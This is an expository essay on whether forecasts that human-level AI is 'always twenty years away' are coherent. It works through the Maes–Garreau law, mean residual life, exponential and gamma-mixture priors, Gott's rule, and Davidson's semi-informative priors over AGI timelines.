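The Maes–Garreau law and the complaint about "always twenty years" imply opposite things about how an individual's predicted date changes over time, though they seem to describe the same habit. A person who always names the year they will turn 80 has a date slip of 0, while someone who says "twenty years" all their life has a date slip of 1.

A group of forecasters can show a constant waiting time even if each member always predicts the same date. In the invented example below, each forecaster predicts that human-level AI will arrive in the year they turn 80. They make this prediction at 48, 58 and 68, then retire. The table gives their waiting times in years.

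| Year of birth | Predicted date | In 1980 | In 1990 | In 2000 | In 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 1992 | 12 | retired | retired | retired |
| 1922 | 2002 | 22 | 12 | retired | retired |
| 1932 | 2012 | 32 | 22 | 12 | retired |
| 1942 | 2022 | not yet active | 32 | 22 | 12 |
| 1952 | 2032 | not yet active | not yet active | 32 | 22 |
| 1962 | 2042 | not yet active | not yet active | not yet active | 32 |
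| Median waiting time | | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |

The typical forecaster is always 58, so the median answer is always "22 years". Between 1980 and 2010, the median date moves from 2002 to 2032, a slip of exactly one year per year. Nobody has changed their mind, but the people who said 2002 have left and been replaced by others who say 2032. A critic who compared the two sets of predictions might wrongly accuse the forecasters of pushing the date back whenever it came near.

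The near-zero correlation with age suggests that real forecasters didn't choose dates to fall within their own lifetimes. But the typical predicted date could still move later over time if people stick to their dates and newcomers name later dates than the people they replace. We can't tell whether this is happening from one prediction per person, so we need to follow the same people over time.

If a group's members stay the same and each keeps to a predicted date, the group's average waiting time will shrink as they age. Kelly noticed that the average predicted date for the Singularity was 2040, which was also when he expected most of the baby boomers, born around 1950, to be dead. (He gave them a lifespan of about 80 years, which would make it 2030.) When most forecasters belong to one generation, a date that is popular for some other reason can easily fall near the end of their lives.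 Testing whether the date depends on age therefore requires forecasts from other generations.

### Kurzweil's 2029

Ray Kurzweil is the best-known example of a forecaster with a fixed date. In his 2005 book, he arrived at 2029 by extrapolating technology trends to the point where we could emulate a human brain, according to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). Armstrong and Sotala quote him calling his forecast that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 one of his "key (and consistent) predictions". By 2026 his date was three years away, so his forecast is not an example of AI always being twenty years away.

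Kurzweil's 2029 date could be an example of the Maes–Garreau law, though. He was born in 1948 and will turn 81 that year, within a year or so of the lifespan that Sotala assumed. The date therefore fits the strong version of the law almost perfectly, but Sotala's test of the weak version would count it as just after his death. Kelly's list instead used 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, when Kurzweil would be 97. That is within his lifetime only because Kelly assumed that everyone would live to 100.

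We can't tell from the match why Kurzweil chose the date, because someone much younger who extrapolated the same trends would get the same year. Shane Legg was in his thirties when he predicted 2028, and in 2025, according to jessicata, he still gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI within three years. His date has not changed in sixteen years, and it is far from the end of his expected life.

Other forecasters have changed their dates far more than a change in life expectancy could explain. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the median dates of one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, as roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020. The first two dates are estimates based on the probability he gave for 2040, but his median still moved by roughly forty years in about two years.

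### Would human-level AI save the forecaster?

Defenders of the law can reply that these tests used the wrong technology. Maes studied predictions of uploading, which might directly save a person from death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that human-level AI doesn't obviously do that. For example, a machine could do an accountant's job without being able to extend anyone's life. So the law may hold for uploading and life extension even if it fails for AI.

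This is a reasonable reply, and no surviving data contradict it. But Kelly wrote that Maes's colleagues thought the first superhuman AI could quickly be persuaded to develop uploading. Anyone who believes this needs only to survive until the AI arrives, so wishful thinking about death should affect their date for AI too. Such people may be the minority that a sample of 55 could miss. To find them, researchers would need to ask forecasters whether they expect AI to extend their own lives, then check whether those who say yes predict AI closer to the end of their life expectancy.

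The law is also supposed to apply only to "favorable" predictions, but the tests combined people who welcomed AI with people who feared it. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction has no reason to hope that it arrives before they die. AI Impacts suggested checking whether people who think AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. This would test for wishful thinking more generally, because people can have hopes about AI that are unrelated to their own deaths.

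Kelly also gave an explanation that didn't involve hope: people struggle to imagine the world after their own deaths, so they place the future they can imagine within their lifetimes. That difficulty should affect predictions of human-level AI as much as predictions of uploading. The reply about the wrong technology therefore doesn't work for this explanation, and Sotala's roughly even split between predicted dates before and after death counts against it.

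## What a constant waiting time commits a forecaster to

Suppose the critics are right about one forecaster, who says year after year that human-level AI is twenty years away. When AI Impacts compared old and new predictions, it accepted that similar answers over several decades are some sign that people aren't using information about the world, which has changed in the meantime. But it thought this evidence weaker than it looks, because some reasonable priors over the date of AI look the same after time has passed.

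Radioactive atoms are the standard example of a constant waiting time. Promethium-145 has a half-life of about 17.7 years, so each atom has an expected remaining life of about 25 years, even if it has already lasted a century. Physicists can repeat this figure every year without being accused of moving the date, because they say in advance that it won't change and can check it on billions of atoms. It would be more worrying if they predicted that a sample would decay in a certain year, then kept naming later years without changing their theory.

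AI has only one history, so nobody can check a forecast of twenty years against a large sample. But we can work out what else a forecaster must believe to keep giving that forecast for as long as human-level AI hasn't arrived.

### How the expected wait changes as time passes

Let t be the number of years since the forecaster's first forecast. Let S(t) be the probability, as they saw it at the start, that human-level AI still won't exist after t years. The expected waiting time at t, written e(t), is the average number of years still to go in the futures where AI hasn't arrived by then:

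e(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ S(u) du / S(t)

The integral adds up the chances that AI still hasn't arrived at each later moment. Dividing by S(t) leaves out the futures in which it has arrived by time t.

The pack of six cards with one ace shows why adding these chances gives an average. You always turn over the first card. You need the second with probability 5/6, the third with probability 4/6, and so on down to 1/6 for the last. These six chances add up to 3.5, the expected number of cards you turn over. After one miss, the expected number of further cards is 3, which is the sum of the remaining five chances, 15/6, divided by the 5/6 chance of missing on the first card.

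Statisticians call e(t) the mean residual life, and actuaries use it to set life insurance rates. *Mean Residual Life* (Guess and Proschan, 1985), a survey of the subject, traces the idea to the third century AD.

To find how e(t) changes, multiply both sides of the formula by S(t), so that e(t)S(t) equals the integral. As t increases, the integral loses a strip of height S(t), so its rate of change is −S(t). Applying the product rule to the other side gives:

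e′(t)S(t) + e(t)S′(t) = −S(t)

The hazard rate h(t) is −S′(t)/S(t), the speed at which S falls as a fraction of its current value. Dividing through by S(t) and rearranging gives:

e′(t) = h(t)e(t) − 1

The −1 accounts for the time that has passed. The other term corrects for learning that AI didn't arrive during that time, which rules out the shortest waits. If AI can't arrive this year, the hazard rate is zero and the expected wait shrinks by a full year.

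For the expected wait to stay constant, the two terms must cancel, so h(t) = 1/e. A constant wait of 20 years therefore requires a constant hazard rate of 0.05 a year. The equation for S becomes S′(t) = −S(t)/e, and its only solution with S(0) = 1 is S(t) = exp(−t/e), the exponential distribution. QuantEcon's *Memoryless Distributions*, a textbook chapter, proves that this is the only distribution over positive times that is memoryless, meaning that the time already waited never affects the chance of waiting any given time longer. So a forecaster who will always give the same mean wait can choose its length but not the shape of the distribution.

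The equation also gives the date slip, which is the yearly change in the mean predicted date, t + e(t). The slip is 1 + e′(t), or h(t)e(t). This can't be negative, so waiting alone never brings the mean date forward. If a forecaster's mean date does come forward, they must have learned something besides the fact that AI hasn't arrived. Shane Legg's date of 2028 didn't move between 2009 and 2025, so either he saw almost no chance of an earlier arrival or encouraging news offset the slip.

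The slip doesn't have to be constant. Guess and Proschan use data from an experiment on 72 guinea pigs infected with tuberculosis. The animals lived 142 days on average. Those still alive on day 79 lived another 79 days on average, so their expected date of death had moved only from day 142 to day 158. By day 249 six were left, and these lived another 208 days on average, to day 457. The slip was about 0.2 days per day over the first period and almost 1.8 over the second. A constant waiting time would need a slip of 1 throughout.

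### Twenty years as a mean and as a median

A forecaster whose expected wait is always twenty years must believe that the chance of human-level AI not having arrived after t years is S(t) = exp(−t/20). The chance that it arrives is therefore 4.9 per cent within one year, 22 per cent within five and 39 per cent within ten.

The median wait is 13.9 years, so this forecaster thinks AI will probably arrive before the date they keep giving. The mean is longer because very long waits are possible, with a 5 per cent chance of more than sixty years.

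Many people who say "twenty years" probably mean that human-level AI has an even chance of arriving by then. If they always say this, S(t + 20) must equal S(t)/2 for every t, where S(t) is the probability that it has not arrived by time t. An exponential distribution with a mean of 28.9 years satisfies this condition, and it makes arrival in the near future less likely than an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 years does.

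| Chance of human-level AI within | Mean wait always 20 years | Median wait always 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.9% | 3.4% |
| 5 years | 22% | 16% |
| 10 years | 39% | 29% |
| 20 years | 63% | 50% |
| 40 years | 86% | 75% |
| 60 years | 95% | 88% |

If the two forecasters had started in 1960, the one who treats twenty years as the mean would have given about a one in twenty chance of reaching 2020 without human-level AI, and the one who treats it as the median would have given one in eight. A wait that long is unlikely under either forecast, but not absurd. But anyone unsure of the hazard rate should have lowered their estimate of it as the years passed, which means their prior wasn't exponential to begin with.

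A constant median remaining wait doesn't require an exponential distribution. Lillo (2005) notes in *On the median residual lifetime and its aging properties* that the median remaining wait at every point in time doesn't determine the whole distribution, although the mean does.

Lin (1994), in *A note on distributions having the almost-lack-of-memory property*, described the distributions that need only look the same after one particular length of time. Under his result, a forecaster with a median of twenty years can spread the first half of the probability over the first twenty years in any way. The next twenty years must then repeat the pattern at half the size, the following twenty at a quarter, and so on. The probability that human-level AI has not arrived after t years is S(t) = 2^(−t/20) × p(t), where p(t) repeats every twenty years. Chukova, Dimitrov and Khalil (1993), in *Characterization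 of probability distributions similar to the exponential*, showed that this is equivalent to a hazard rate that repeats in a regular cycle.

Suppose research funding alternates between ten lean years and ten good ones, and the chance of human-level AI is 1 per cent in each lean year and 5.8 per cent in each good year. Any twenty-year period contains ten of each, so the chance of human-level AI within the next twenty years is always one half. But the mean wait is about 33 years when a lean decade begins and about 26 when a good one begins. The forecaster can truthfully give the same twenty-year median for ever, even though their view of the coming year keeps changing.

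This exception holds only if the cycle fits exactly into the median wait. With a 23-year cycle, the median would move up and down as well. Marsaglia and Tubilla (1975), in *A Note on the "Lack of Memory" Property of the Exponential Distribution*, found that only the exponential distribution is even "occasionally forgetful". A distribution that looks the same after waits of two different lengths must be exponential, unless some cycle fits a whole number of times into both.

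Even when a cycle fits into both, the forecaster's figures have to agree with each other. A forecaster can say once, without contradiction, that AI has a one in four chance of arriving within ten years and an even chance within twenty. But someone who always gives the next ten years a one in four chance must put the chance of two decades passing without AI at 0.75 × 0.75, or 56 per cent. That leaves a 44 per cent chance of AI within twenty years, not the 50 per cent they forecast.

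### Why a date that moves back every year can be fair

The forecast date moves later in futures where human-level AI hasn't arrived yet, but early arrivals in other futures can balance those delays. Critics who find it suspicious that the date always moves in the same direction see only the futures in which human-level AI hasn't arrived.

If AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving on 31 December each year, the mean wait on 1 January is twenty years. In 95 of 100 equally likely versions of the coming year, AI does not arrive and the mean date moves one year later. In the other five, AI arrives at the end of the year, 19 years before the forecaster's mean date. The later shifts total 95 years and the earlier ones total 5 × 19 = 95 years, so the average change is zero. The mean date is therefore a martingale, even though it moves later in 95 per cent of cases.

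If AI could arrive on any day, there would be a chance of about one in 7,300 each day that it arrives and the forecast date moves almost exactly twenty years earlier. On every other day, the date would move one day later. Over 7,300 days, the expected movement in each direction is twenty years, so the two again cancel out.

The slip equation describes the same balance. As long as AI has not arrived, the mean date moves later by h(t)e(t) per year. The hazard rate h(t) is the chance per year that AI arrives and the mean date suddenly drops, and e(t) is the size of that drop. So any coherent slip exactly offsets the possibility of early arrival.

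The argument only helps forecasters who take seriously the possibility that AI will arrive in the coming year. Suppose someone gives a mean wait of twenty years but thinks the chance of AI in the coming year is 0.1 per cent. If they will say "twenty years" again next January unless AI has arrived, they should expect their mean date to move later by 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 19 = 0.98 years. With a mean wait of twenty years today, they should instead expect to say "nineteen years" next January. If they already know they will say "twenty", their mean date today is too early.

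The balance is exact for means but not for medians. If the median is always twenty years away and AI can arrive only at the end of a year, each year there is a 3.4 per cent chance that AI arrives and the median date comes forward by 19 years, and a 96.6 per cent chance that it does not and the date moves back by one. A coherent forecaster can expect their median date to slip by about 0.3 years per year on average, even counting the futures in which AI arrives early.

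The chance of AI arriving by a fixed date does stay the same on average. In the same example, a forecaster who in 2020 gives AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2040 should lower this to 48.2 per cent after a year without it. The 3.4 per cent chance that AI arrives during that year, which would raise the figure to 100 per cent, exactly offsets this fall.

### Two tests of a repeated forecast

Most published predictions give only a single year, which isn't enough to show whether the forecaster's beliefs are consistent. We also need to know what they think about the near future.

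Under an exponential distribution, the likeliest single year for human-level AI is always the next one. With a mean of twenty years, the coming year has a 4.9 per cent chance and the twentieth year from now only 1.9 per cent, because AI will probably have arrived before then. This is very different from what people usually picture when they hear "about twenty years", which is a cluster of likely dates around the twentieth year and hardly any chance of AI in the next few. (A constant median with a funding cycle can make a later year likeliest, but only during the lean part of each cycle.)

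The first test is therefore whether the forecaster rules out the near future. It is coherent to say in 2020 that human-level AI is about twenty years away and certainly won't arrive within ten. But suppose the forecaster already knows they will repeat this forecast every ten years. In 2030 they will rule out everything before 2040, in 2040 they will rule out everything before 2050, and so on, so every date is eventually ruled out. A forecaster who will always rule out the next ten years is committed to "never", whatever waiting time they give.

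I. J. Good's predictions come close to this pattern, because his 1970 range (1984 to 2004) leaves out most of his 1959 range (about 1972 to 1989). But he didn't claim certainty for either range, and he may have learned during the 1960s that the problem was harder than he had thought. To show that his forecasts were incoherent, we would need to know that in 1959 he already expected to give the later range in 1970.

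The second test applies to forecasters who give human-level AI a small chance of arriving soon. Suppose someone always gives it a 5 per cent chance of arriving in the next ten years. The chance that it has not arrived after n decades is 0.95 to the power n. This is 51 per cent after thirteen decades and 49 per cent after fourteen, so the median wait is about 135 years.

| Chance always given to the next ten years | Median wait | Mean wait |
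|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 690 years | about 995 years |
| 5% | about 135 years | about 195 years |
| 10% | about 66 years | about 95 years |
| 20% | about 31 years | about 45 years |
| 29% | about 20 years | about 29 years |
| 39% | about 14 years | about 20 years |

A forecast of 5 per cent within ten years and an even chance within twenty is coherent, as long as the forecaster is willing to change it. It gives 5 per cent to the first decade and 45 per cent to the second. If the first decade passes without human-level AI or any relevant news, the forecaster should divide the second decade's 45 per cent by the 95 per cent that remains, which gives about 47 per cent for the next ten years. To say "5 per cent" again, they must have learned something that justifies lowering the figure from 47.

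### Why news doesn't remove the commitment

So far, we have mostly assumed that the forecaster learns only that human-level AI hasn't arrived. Real forecasters also see breakthroughs, disappointing experiments and budget cuts. Basing each forecast on the latest news doesn't let them avoid these conclusions if the news would never change their answer.

Suppose a forecaster speaks every ten years and, as long as human-level AI has not arrived, always gives it a 5 per cent chance of arriving in the next decade, whatever else has happened. By the rules of conditional probability, the chance of no human-level AI within twenty years is the chance that it doesn't arrive in the first decade, which is 0.95, multiplied by the chance that it doesn't arrive in the second, given that it didn't arrive in the first.

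After ten years without AI, the forecaster could be in any of several situations. There might have been a breakthrough, a collapse in funding, both or neither. The forecaster knows that in each situation they will put the chance of another decade without AI at 0.95. To be coherent, they must also say today that the chance will be 0.95 if that situation arises. The second number is the average of these chances, weighted by how likely each situation is. Since the chances are all 0.95, their average is 0.95 whatever the weights.

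So the chance of no AI within twenty years is 0.95 × 0.95. The same step works for the third decade and every later one. More generally, if the forecaster gives a chance p to each coming period in every situation without AI, the chance of getting through n periods is:

P(no AI after n periods) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The calculation no longer depends on the news. The same averaging works for the expected wait. If it is twenty years at every moment in every situation where AI has not yet arrived, its average over those situations is also twenty years. The exponential distribution then follows as before.

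Few people would repeat exactly the same percentage, but the result requires only that the forecaster never give the next decade more than 5 per cent. The chance of n decades passing without human-level AI is then at least 0.95ⁿ, so the median wait is more than 130 years. Someone who regularly says "a few per cent at most" about the next decade can't also hold that AI will probably arrive this century, unless they can describe a situation, before AI arrives, in which they would give a much higher figure.

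The formula also leaves the forecaster little room for uncertainty about whether human-level AI will ever arrive. If p is zero, they are certain it never will. If p is the same positive number in every situation, they are certain it eventually will, because the chance of n periods passing without it shrinks towards zero as n grows.

Suppose instead that the forecaster gives "never" a 10 per cent chance and plans to say "an even chance within twenty years" every twenty years. These forecasts imply that the chance that human-level AI will not have arrived is 50 per cent after twenty years, 25 per cent after forty and 12.5 per cent after sixty. "Never" accounts for 10 of those last 12.5 percentage points, so if AI hasn't arrived after sixty years, the forecaster must think there is an 80 per cent chance that it never will. That leaves at most a 20 per cent chance that it arrives in the next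 twenty years, so the forecaster can make the even-chance forecast three times but not a fourth.

The proof applies only if the forecaster would give the same answer in every situation they consider possible, including those that never happen. Someone who said "twenty years" in 1990, 2000 and 2010 might have said "five" after a breakthrough that didn't occur. Their published record would be the same as that of someone who would have said "twenty" regardless. To tell the two apart, we would have to ask them in advance which results would change their answer, and by how much.

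## Which priors keep the waiting time constant as years pass

We assume for now that the only news each year is that human-level AI hasn't arrived, so the prior alone determines whether the mean waiting time shrinks, stays constant or grows. Only an exponential prior keeps it constant for ever. But people have been forecasting human-level AI for only about seventy years, and a prior of another shape might keep the waiting time near twenty years for that long.

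### Seven priors that start at twenty years

The table below compares seven priors that all start with a mean wait of twenty years. The normal prior is centred on year 20 with a standard deviation of five years, and the uniform prior makes every moment in the first forty years equally likely. In the hidden-steps row, human-level AI needs four discoveries, one after another. Each takes five years on average and has a constant hazard rate, but the forecaster can't tell how many have already been made.

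A log-uniform prior gives the same probability to every doubling of the wait, so a wait of four to eight years is as likely as one of twenty to forty. It needs a shortest and a longest possible wait, here one year and about 91 years. In the last two rows, the hazard rate is constant but the forecaster doesn't know how high it is, and a and b describe that uncertainty.

| Prior | Start | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 | Year 70 | Chance of reaching year 70 without AI |
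|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20 | 10.3 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 | practically zero |
| Uniform over 40 years | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | time has run out | time has run out | zero |
| Four hidden steps | 20 | 12.1 | 9.0 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 0.05% |
| Exponential | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 3.0% |
| Log-uniform, 1 to 91 years | 20 | 27 | 27 | 25 | 22 | 10 | 6% |
| Unknown rate, a = 21, b = 400 | 20 | 20.5 | 21 | 21.5 | 22 | 23.5 | 3.4% |
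| Unknown rate, a = 2, b = 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 90 | 4.9% |

The normal prior almost rules out arrival after year 35, so a forecaster who reaches year 30 without AI must expect it within two years. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) rejects the normal distribution over calendar time for this reason. If 500 years of sustained effort had failed, forecasters should not grow more confident each year that AI will arrive in the next.

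Under the uniform prior, each year without human-level AI removes one year from the front of the range and moves its midpoint half a year later, so the waiting time falls by half a year per year. With hidden steps, the waiting time falls towards five years, the average length of the last step. After 70 such years, there is an 80 per cent chance that only that step remains.

The log-uniform row is more surprising, because its waiting time stays between 19 and 27 years for nearly fifty years. After a dip in the first year, it climbs to about 27 years, returns to 20 in year 46 and then falls quickly as the end of the range approaches. A forecaster with this prior would say "about twenty years" or "about twenty-five" for most of a career, even though the prior isn't exponential and has a firm last date. Davidson thinks a prior of this kind makes sense only if the forecaster has some reason for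 the end-point, such as an amount of computing power that would almost certainly be enough. Without such a reason, both the last date and the waiting time are arbitrary.

### What it costs to keep the answer near twenty

The exponential forecaster treats the hazard rate as constant and known to be exactly 5 per cent a year. Sometimes there are enough data for this kind of confidence. *Is there a cap on longevity* (2021), a statistical study of people who lived past 110, estimates that they have a 50 per cent chance of surviving each further year, whatever their age, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 46 to 53 per cent. The interval is that narrow because the study had data on many deaths, whereas there are no observed arrivals of human-level AI.

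Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a hazard rate with a gamma distribution, which has a shape *a* and a rate *b*. It represents roughly what a forecaster would believe after seeing *a* arrivals in *b* years. The average hazard rate is *a*/*b*, and a larger *a* means more confidence in that average.

If the hazard rate is known to be λ, the chance of no AI by year t is exp(−λt). Averaging this over the gamma distribution gives:

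S(t) = (b/(b + t))ᵃ

The formula for the mean wait then gives:

e(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ (b/(b + u))ᵃ du / (b/(b + t))ᵃ = (b + t)/(a − 1)

The mean wait is finite only if a is greater than 1, because otherwise very low hazard rates are too likely. Each year without human-level AI adds one to b and leaves a unchanged, so the mean wait grows by 1/(a − 1) years per year. It grows because such a year is more likely if the hazard rate is low, so the forecaster shifts belief towards low rates.

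With a = 2 and b = 20, the expected wait grows by a full year every year. A forecaster who started in 1956 with a mean date of 1976 would have a mean date of 2116 by 2026. With a = 21 and b = 400, the wait grows by only a twentieth of a year per year and reaches 23.5 years after seventy years, which most people would still call "about twenty". But this forecaster has to be 95 per cent sure at the outset that the hazard rate is between 3.2 and 7.7 per cent a year, compared with 1.2 to 28 per cent for the first forecaster. A shape of 21 is the confidence you might have after seeing 21 comparable inventions arrive in 400 years of trying, and it is hard to see what could have justified that confidence about AI in the 1950s.

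### Seventy years without an arrival

People usually date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, which makes the field 70 years old in 2026. If the hazard rate had been 5 per cent a year throughout, the chance of reaching 2026 without human-level AI would have been exp(−3.5), or about 3 per cent.

To judge the 5 per cent rate, we need to know how much more probable the same seventy years would have been under a different rate. Suppose a forecaster starts with even odds between 5 per cent a year and 0.5 per cent a year. Their mean wait is 110 years, halfway between 20 and 200. The chance of seventy years without human-level AI is 70 per cent under the lower rate, about 23 times as high as under the 5 per cent rate. After those seventy years, the forecaster gives the 5 per cent rate only a 4 per cent chance, and their mean wait is about 193 years.

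We can also ask how sure of the 5 per cent rate they must be at the start to keep saying "twenty".

| Initial confidence in 5% a year (the rest on 0.5%) | Mean wait at the start | Mean wait after 70 years | Confidence in 5% after 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 110 years | 193 years | 4% |
| 90% | 38 years | 150 years | 28% |
| 99% | 22 years | 54 years | 81% |
| 99.9% | 20 years | 24 years | 98% |

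Even a forecaster who is 99 per cent sure ends up with a waiting time of 54 years. To stay near twenty, the forecaster needs odds of about a thousand to one, even against a single rival hypothesis. This is the strongest argument against someone who claims to have held a constant forecast of "twenty years" since the 1950s with no news except that AI hadn't arrived.

The delay is much weaker evidence against the forecast of someone who started later. A hazard rate of 5 per cent a year since 2000 would give a 27 per cent chance of no human-level AI by 2026, and the rival rate of 0.5 per cent would make that outcome only about three times as likely.

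Some forecasters also allow for the possibility that human-level AI never arrives, so they give a mean waiting time that applies only if it does. If they put 10 per cent on "never" and the rest on the exponential prior, this conditional mean stays at exactly twenty years. After seventy years without human-level AI, they can still say "twenty years, if it comes at all", but the chance of "never" has risen to 79 per cent, and the chance of human-level AI in the next twenty years has fallen from 57 per cent to 14 per cent.

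### Judging the wait by the age of the field

A forecaster with no idea of the hazard rate might estimate the waiting time from the age of the field alone, using a rule proposed by the physicist J. Richard Gott. If there is nothing special about when we observe something, we should expect to be at a random point in its lifetime. There is then a 95 per cent chance that we are in the middle 95 per cent of that lifetime, which means the time left is between 1/39 of its present age and 39 times its present age. For a search for human-level AI that began in 1956, this gives a range in 2026 of about 1.8 to 2,730 years. The median is 70 years, the same as the age of the search.

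The philosophers Monton and Kierland defend the core of this idea in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds two, one that has been erupting for ten minutes and another that has been erupting for years. Arriving just in time to see the older geyser stop would be much more surprising than seeing the younger one stop, so the visitor should expect the older one to continue for longer.

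Monton and Kierland also show that Gott's rule depends on a prior that gives a total duration T a density proportional to 1/T, so each doubling of T has equal weight. The chance that an observer arrives at one particular moment in the process is also proportional to 1/T, since a longer process has more moments at which to arrive. Multiplying the two gives a density proportional to 1/T² for durations longer than the present age t, so the chance of lasting at least another x years is t/(t + x). This is the unknown-rate formula with a = 1 and, before the search begins, b = 0.

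The median wait therefore grows by one year per year. A Gott-style forecaster would have said "twenty years" only in 1976, when the field was twenty years old. The mean wait is always infinite. If the mean wait is instead a fixed multiple of the age, the distribution is still a power law, as *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives in an appendix. With a = 2 and b = 0, the mean wait equals the age, so it also grows each year.

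The best argument for the 1/T prior comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who proved that only this prior makes the predictions independent of both the units and the starting date. The philosopher Elliott Sober replied that how age relates to remaining life is an empirical question, so someone without data should collect some. Monton and Kierland find this too strict, since it would leave Sober equally unsurprised whichever geyser stopped. Still, they agree with Gott that his rule is only for people who lack better information, such as a known decay rate.

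We have some better information about AI. Ambitious research projects seldom succeed in their first year, yet Gott's rule gives a one-year-old field an even chance of finishing within another year. Davidson compares this to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month. The rule is more reasonable for a field that has lasted much longer than people expected, because its age then matters more than their initial beliefs.

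*Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013) bases its estimate of about 60 years on this kind of power law, but applies it to a slightly different event. That event is the point when researchers know how much work remains, which the paper compares to a plane starting to taxi to the runway. MIRI's *New Paper*, a notice of this work, quotes its conclusion that the power law gives more reason to prepare for the near term than a normal distribution with the same median. With a median of 60 years, the power law gives a 14 per cent chance that the event will happen in the next ten years, while a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 years gives less than 0.1 per cent.

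### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In his report, Davidson tries to keep the useful part of such reasoning while adding common sense about how hard inventions are. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then asks what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and had heard only how much effort was going into AI each year and that AGI hadn't arrived.

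He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. Before the first trial, the rule assumes that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures, the chance of success next year is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failed years by the end of 2019, the rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year and about 20 per cent by 2036.

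The trouble is that the same rule gave AGI a 50 per cent chance in the first year of research and 91 per cent in the first ten. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the figure for ten years becomes 99 per cent. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

- The *first-trial probability*, 1/N, is the chance of success on the first trial. Laplace's rule has N = 2.
- The number of *virtual successes*, v, controls how slowly failures lower that chance. Laplace's rule has v = 1.
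- The *start time* is when failures begin to count.
- The *trial definition* says what one trial is, such as a calendar year or a certain increase in research effort.

After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is:

1/(N + n/v)

For short trials, this is the unknown-rate prior in another notation. The number of virtual successes v is the shape a, and N is b/a. A constant waiting time corresponds to an infinite number of virtual successes, because n/v is then always zero. Davidson mentions but rejects this case, which would mean that 10,000 years of failed effort shouldn't change the forecast for the following year.

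He chooses v by considering how much failures should change someone's estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and a century passes without success, 0.1 virtual successes would lower the chance for the next year to 1/1,100, which he finds far too large a change. With 10, the chance would fall only to 1/110, which he finds too small a change. He settles on 0.5 to 1 and would be surprised if other people preferred values far outside 0.5 to 2. The near-constant forecaster in the first table has 21 virtual successes, well above that range.

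The first-trial probability matters most for Davidson's results, and he admits that the evidence for it is weak. He draws on a list of 11 major achievements in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years, and on AI Impacts' finding that a notable unsolved conjecture in mathematics has about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in a given year. He also considers how rarely technologies transform work and society. He favours 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure, and thinks anything above 1/50 would be hard to justify. Both unknown-rate forecasters in the first table have first-trial probabilities well above that, at 1/10 and about 1/19, so on Davidson's view their mistake was to forecast "twenty years" in 1956.

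With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the median wait starts at 299 years. By 2020, after 64 failures, it has risen to 363 years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4 per cent. The failures make little difference because someone who already expects a wait of centuries learns little from a few decades without success. Davidson warns sceptics that decades of failure can't by themselves justify a very low chance of AGI soon. To reach a very low figure, they must have thought the problem extremely hard to begin with.

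In a forum discussion of the report, which Open Philanthropy posted, he gives an example in which a forecaster who is more optimistic about AGI in 1956 becomes less optimistic by 2020. The forecaster starts with 20 per cent on AGI being impossible and 80 per cent on Laplace's rule. Laplace's rule made AGI very likely to arrive long before 2020, so its absence raises the probability of "impossible" to more than 90 per cent and leaves less than 2 per cent for AGI by 2036. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 instead of 1/2, "impossible" rises only to 29 per cent, and AGI by 2036 gets 6.3 per cent.

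### When to start the clock

Only forecasters who use an exponential distribution can avoid specifying when the search began. For example, with a = 2 and b = 20, the mean wait in 2026 is 90 years if the clock started in 1956, 46 if it started in 2000 and 30 if it started in 2016.

Davidson considers several start dates besides 1956. By about 2000, people could afford roughly as much computing power as a human brain has. The first digital computer dates from 1945, and in about 1650 philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols. One could even start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. The table gives his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 for some of these dates, assuming one virtual success and no AGI by 2020.

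| First-trial probability | 2000 | 1956 | 1650 | 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |

The last column is misleading, as Davidson points out, because it counts a Bronze Age year as an attempt equal to a year in the 1990s. When he weights years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts for only 139 to 220 modern years, so very early start dates change the forecast much less. Among more recent start dates, the choice matters mainly to people who were initially optimistic.

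This freedom makes it easy to keep the answer near twenty. Suppose the forecaster with a = 2 and b = 20 announces every ten years that the real search has only now begun. The mean wait climbs from 20 to 30 years, drops back to 20 and climbs again, indefinitely. Restarting the clock can be justified. If computers before 2000 were too slow for any program to succeed, the failures in those years are little evidence about the chances afterwards. But a forecaster who knew that in 1970 should have given a longer wait then. And one who expects to restart the clock in ten years already believes that the real search won't have begun before then, so they shouldn't now give the next ten years a substantial chance of success.

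### When effort keeps growing

So far every calendar year since the start has counted the same, though the field has grown a great deal. Suppose instead that success depends on the total effort spent so far, H, measured in researcher-years, and that nobody knows how much effort human-level AI requires. We can put effort in place of time in the unknown-rate formula, so that the chance of still having no AI after effort H is:

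S = (b/(b + H))ᵃ

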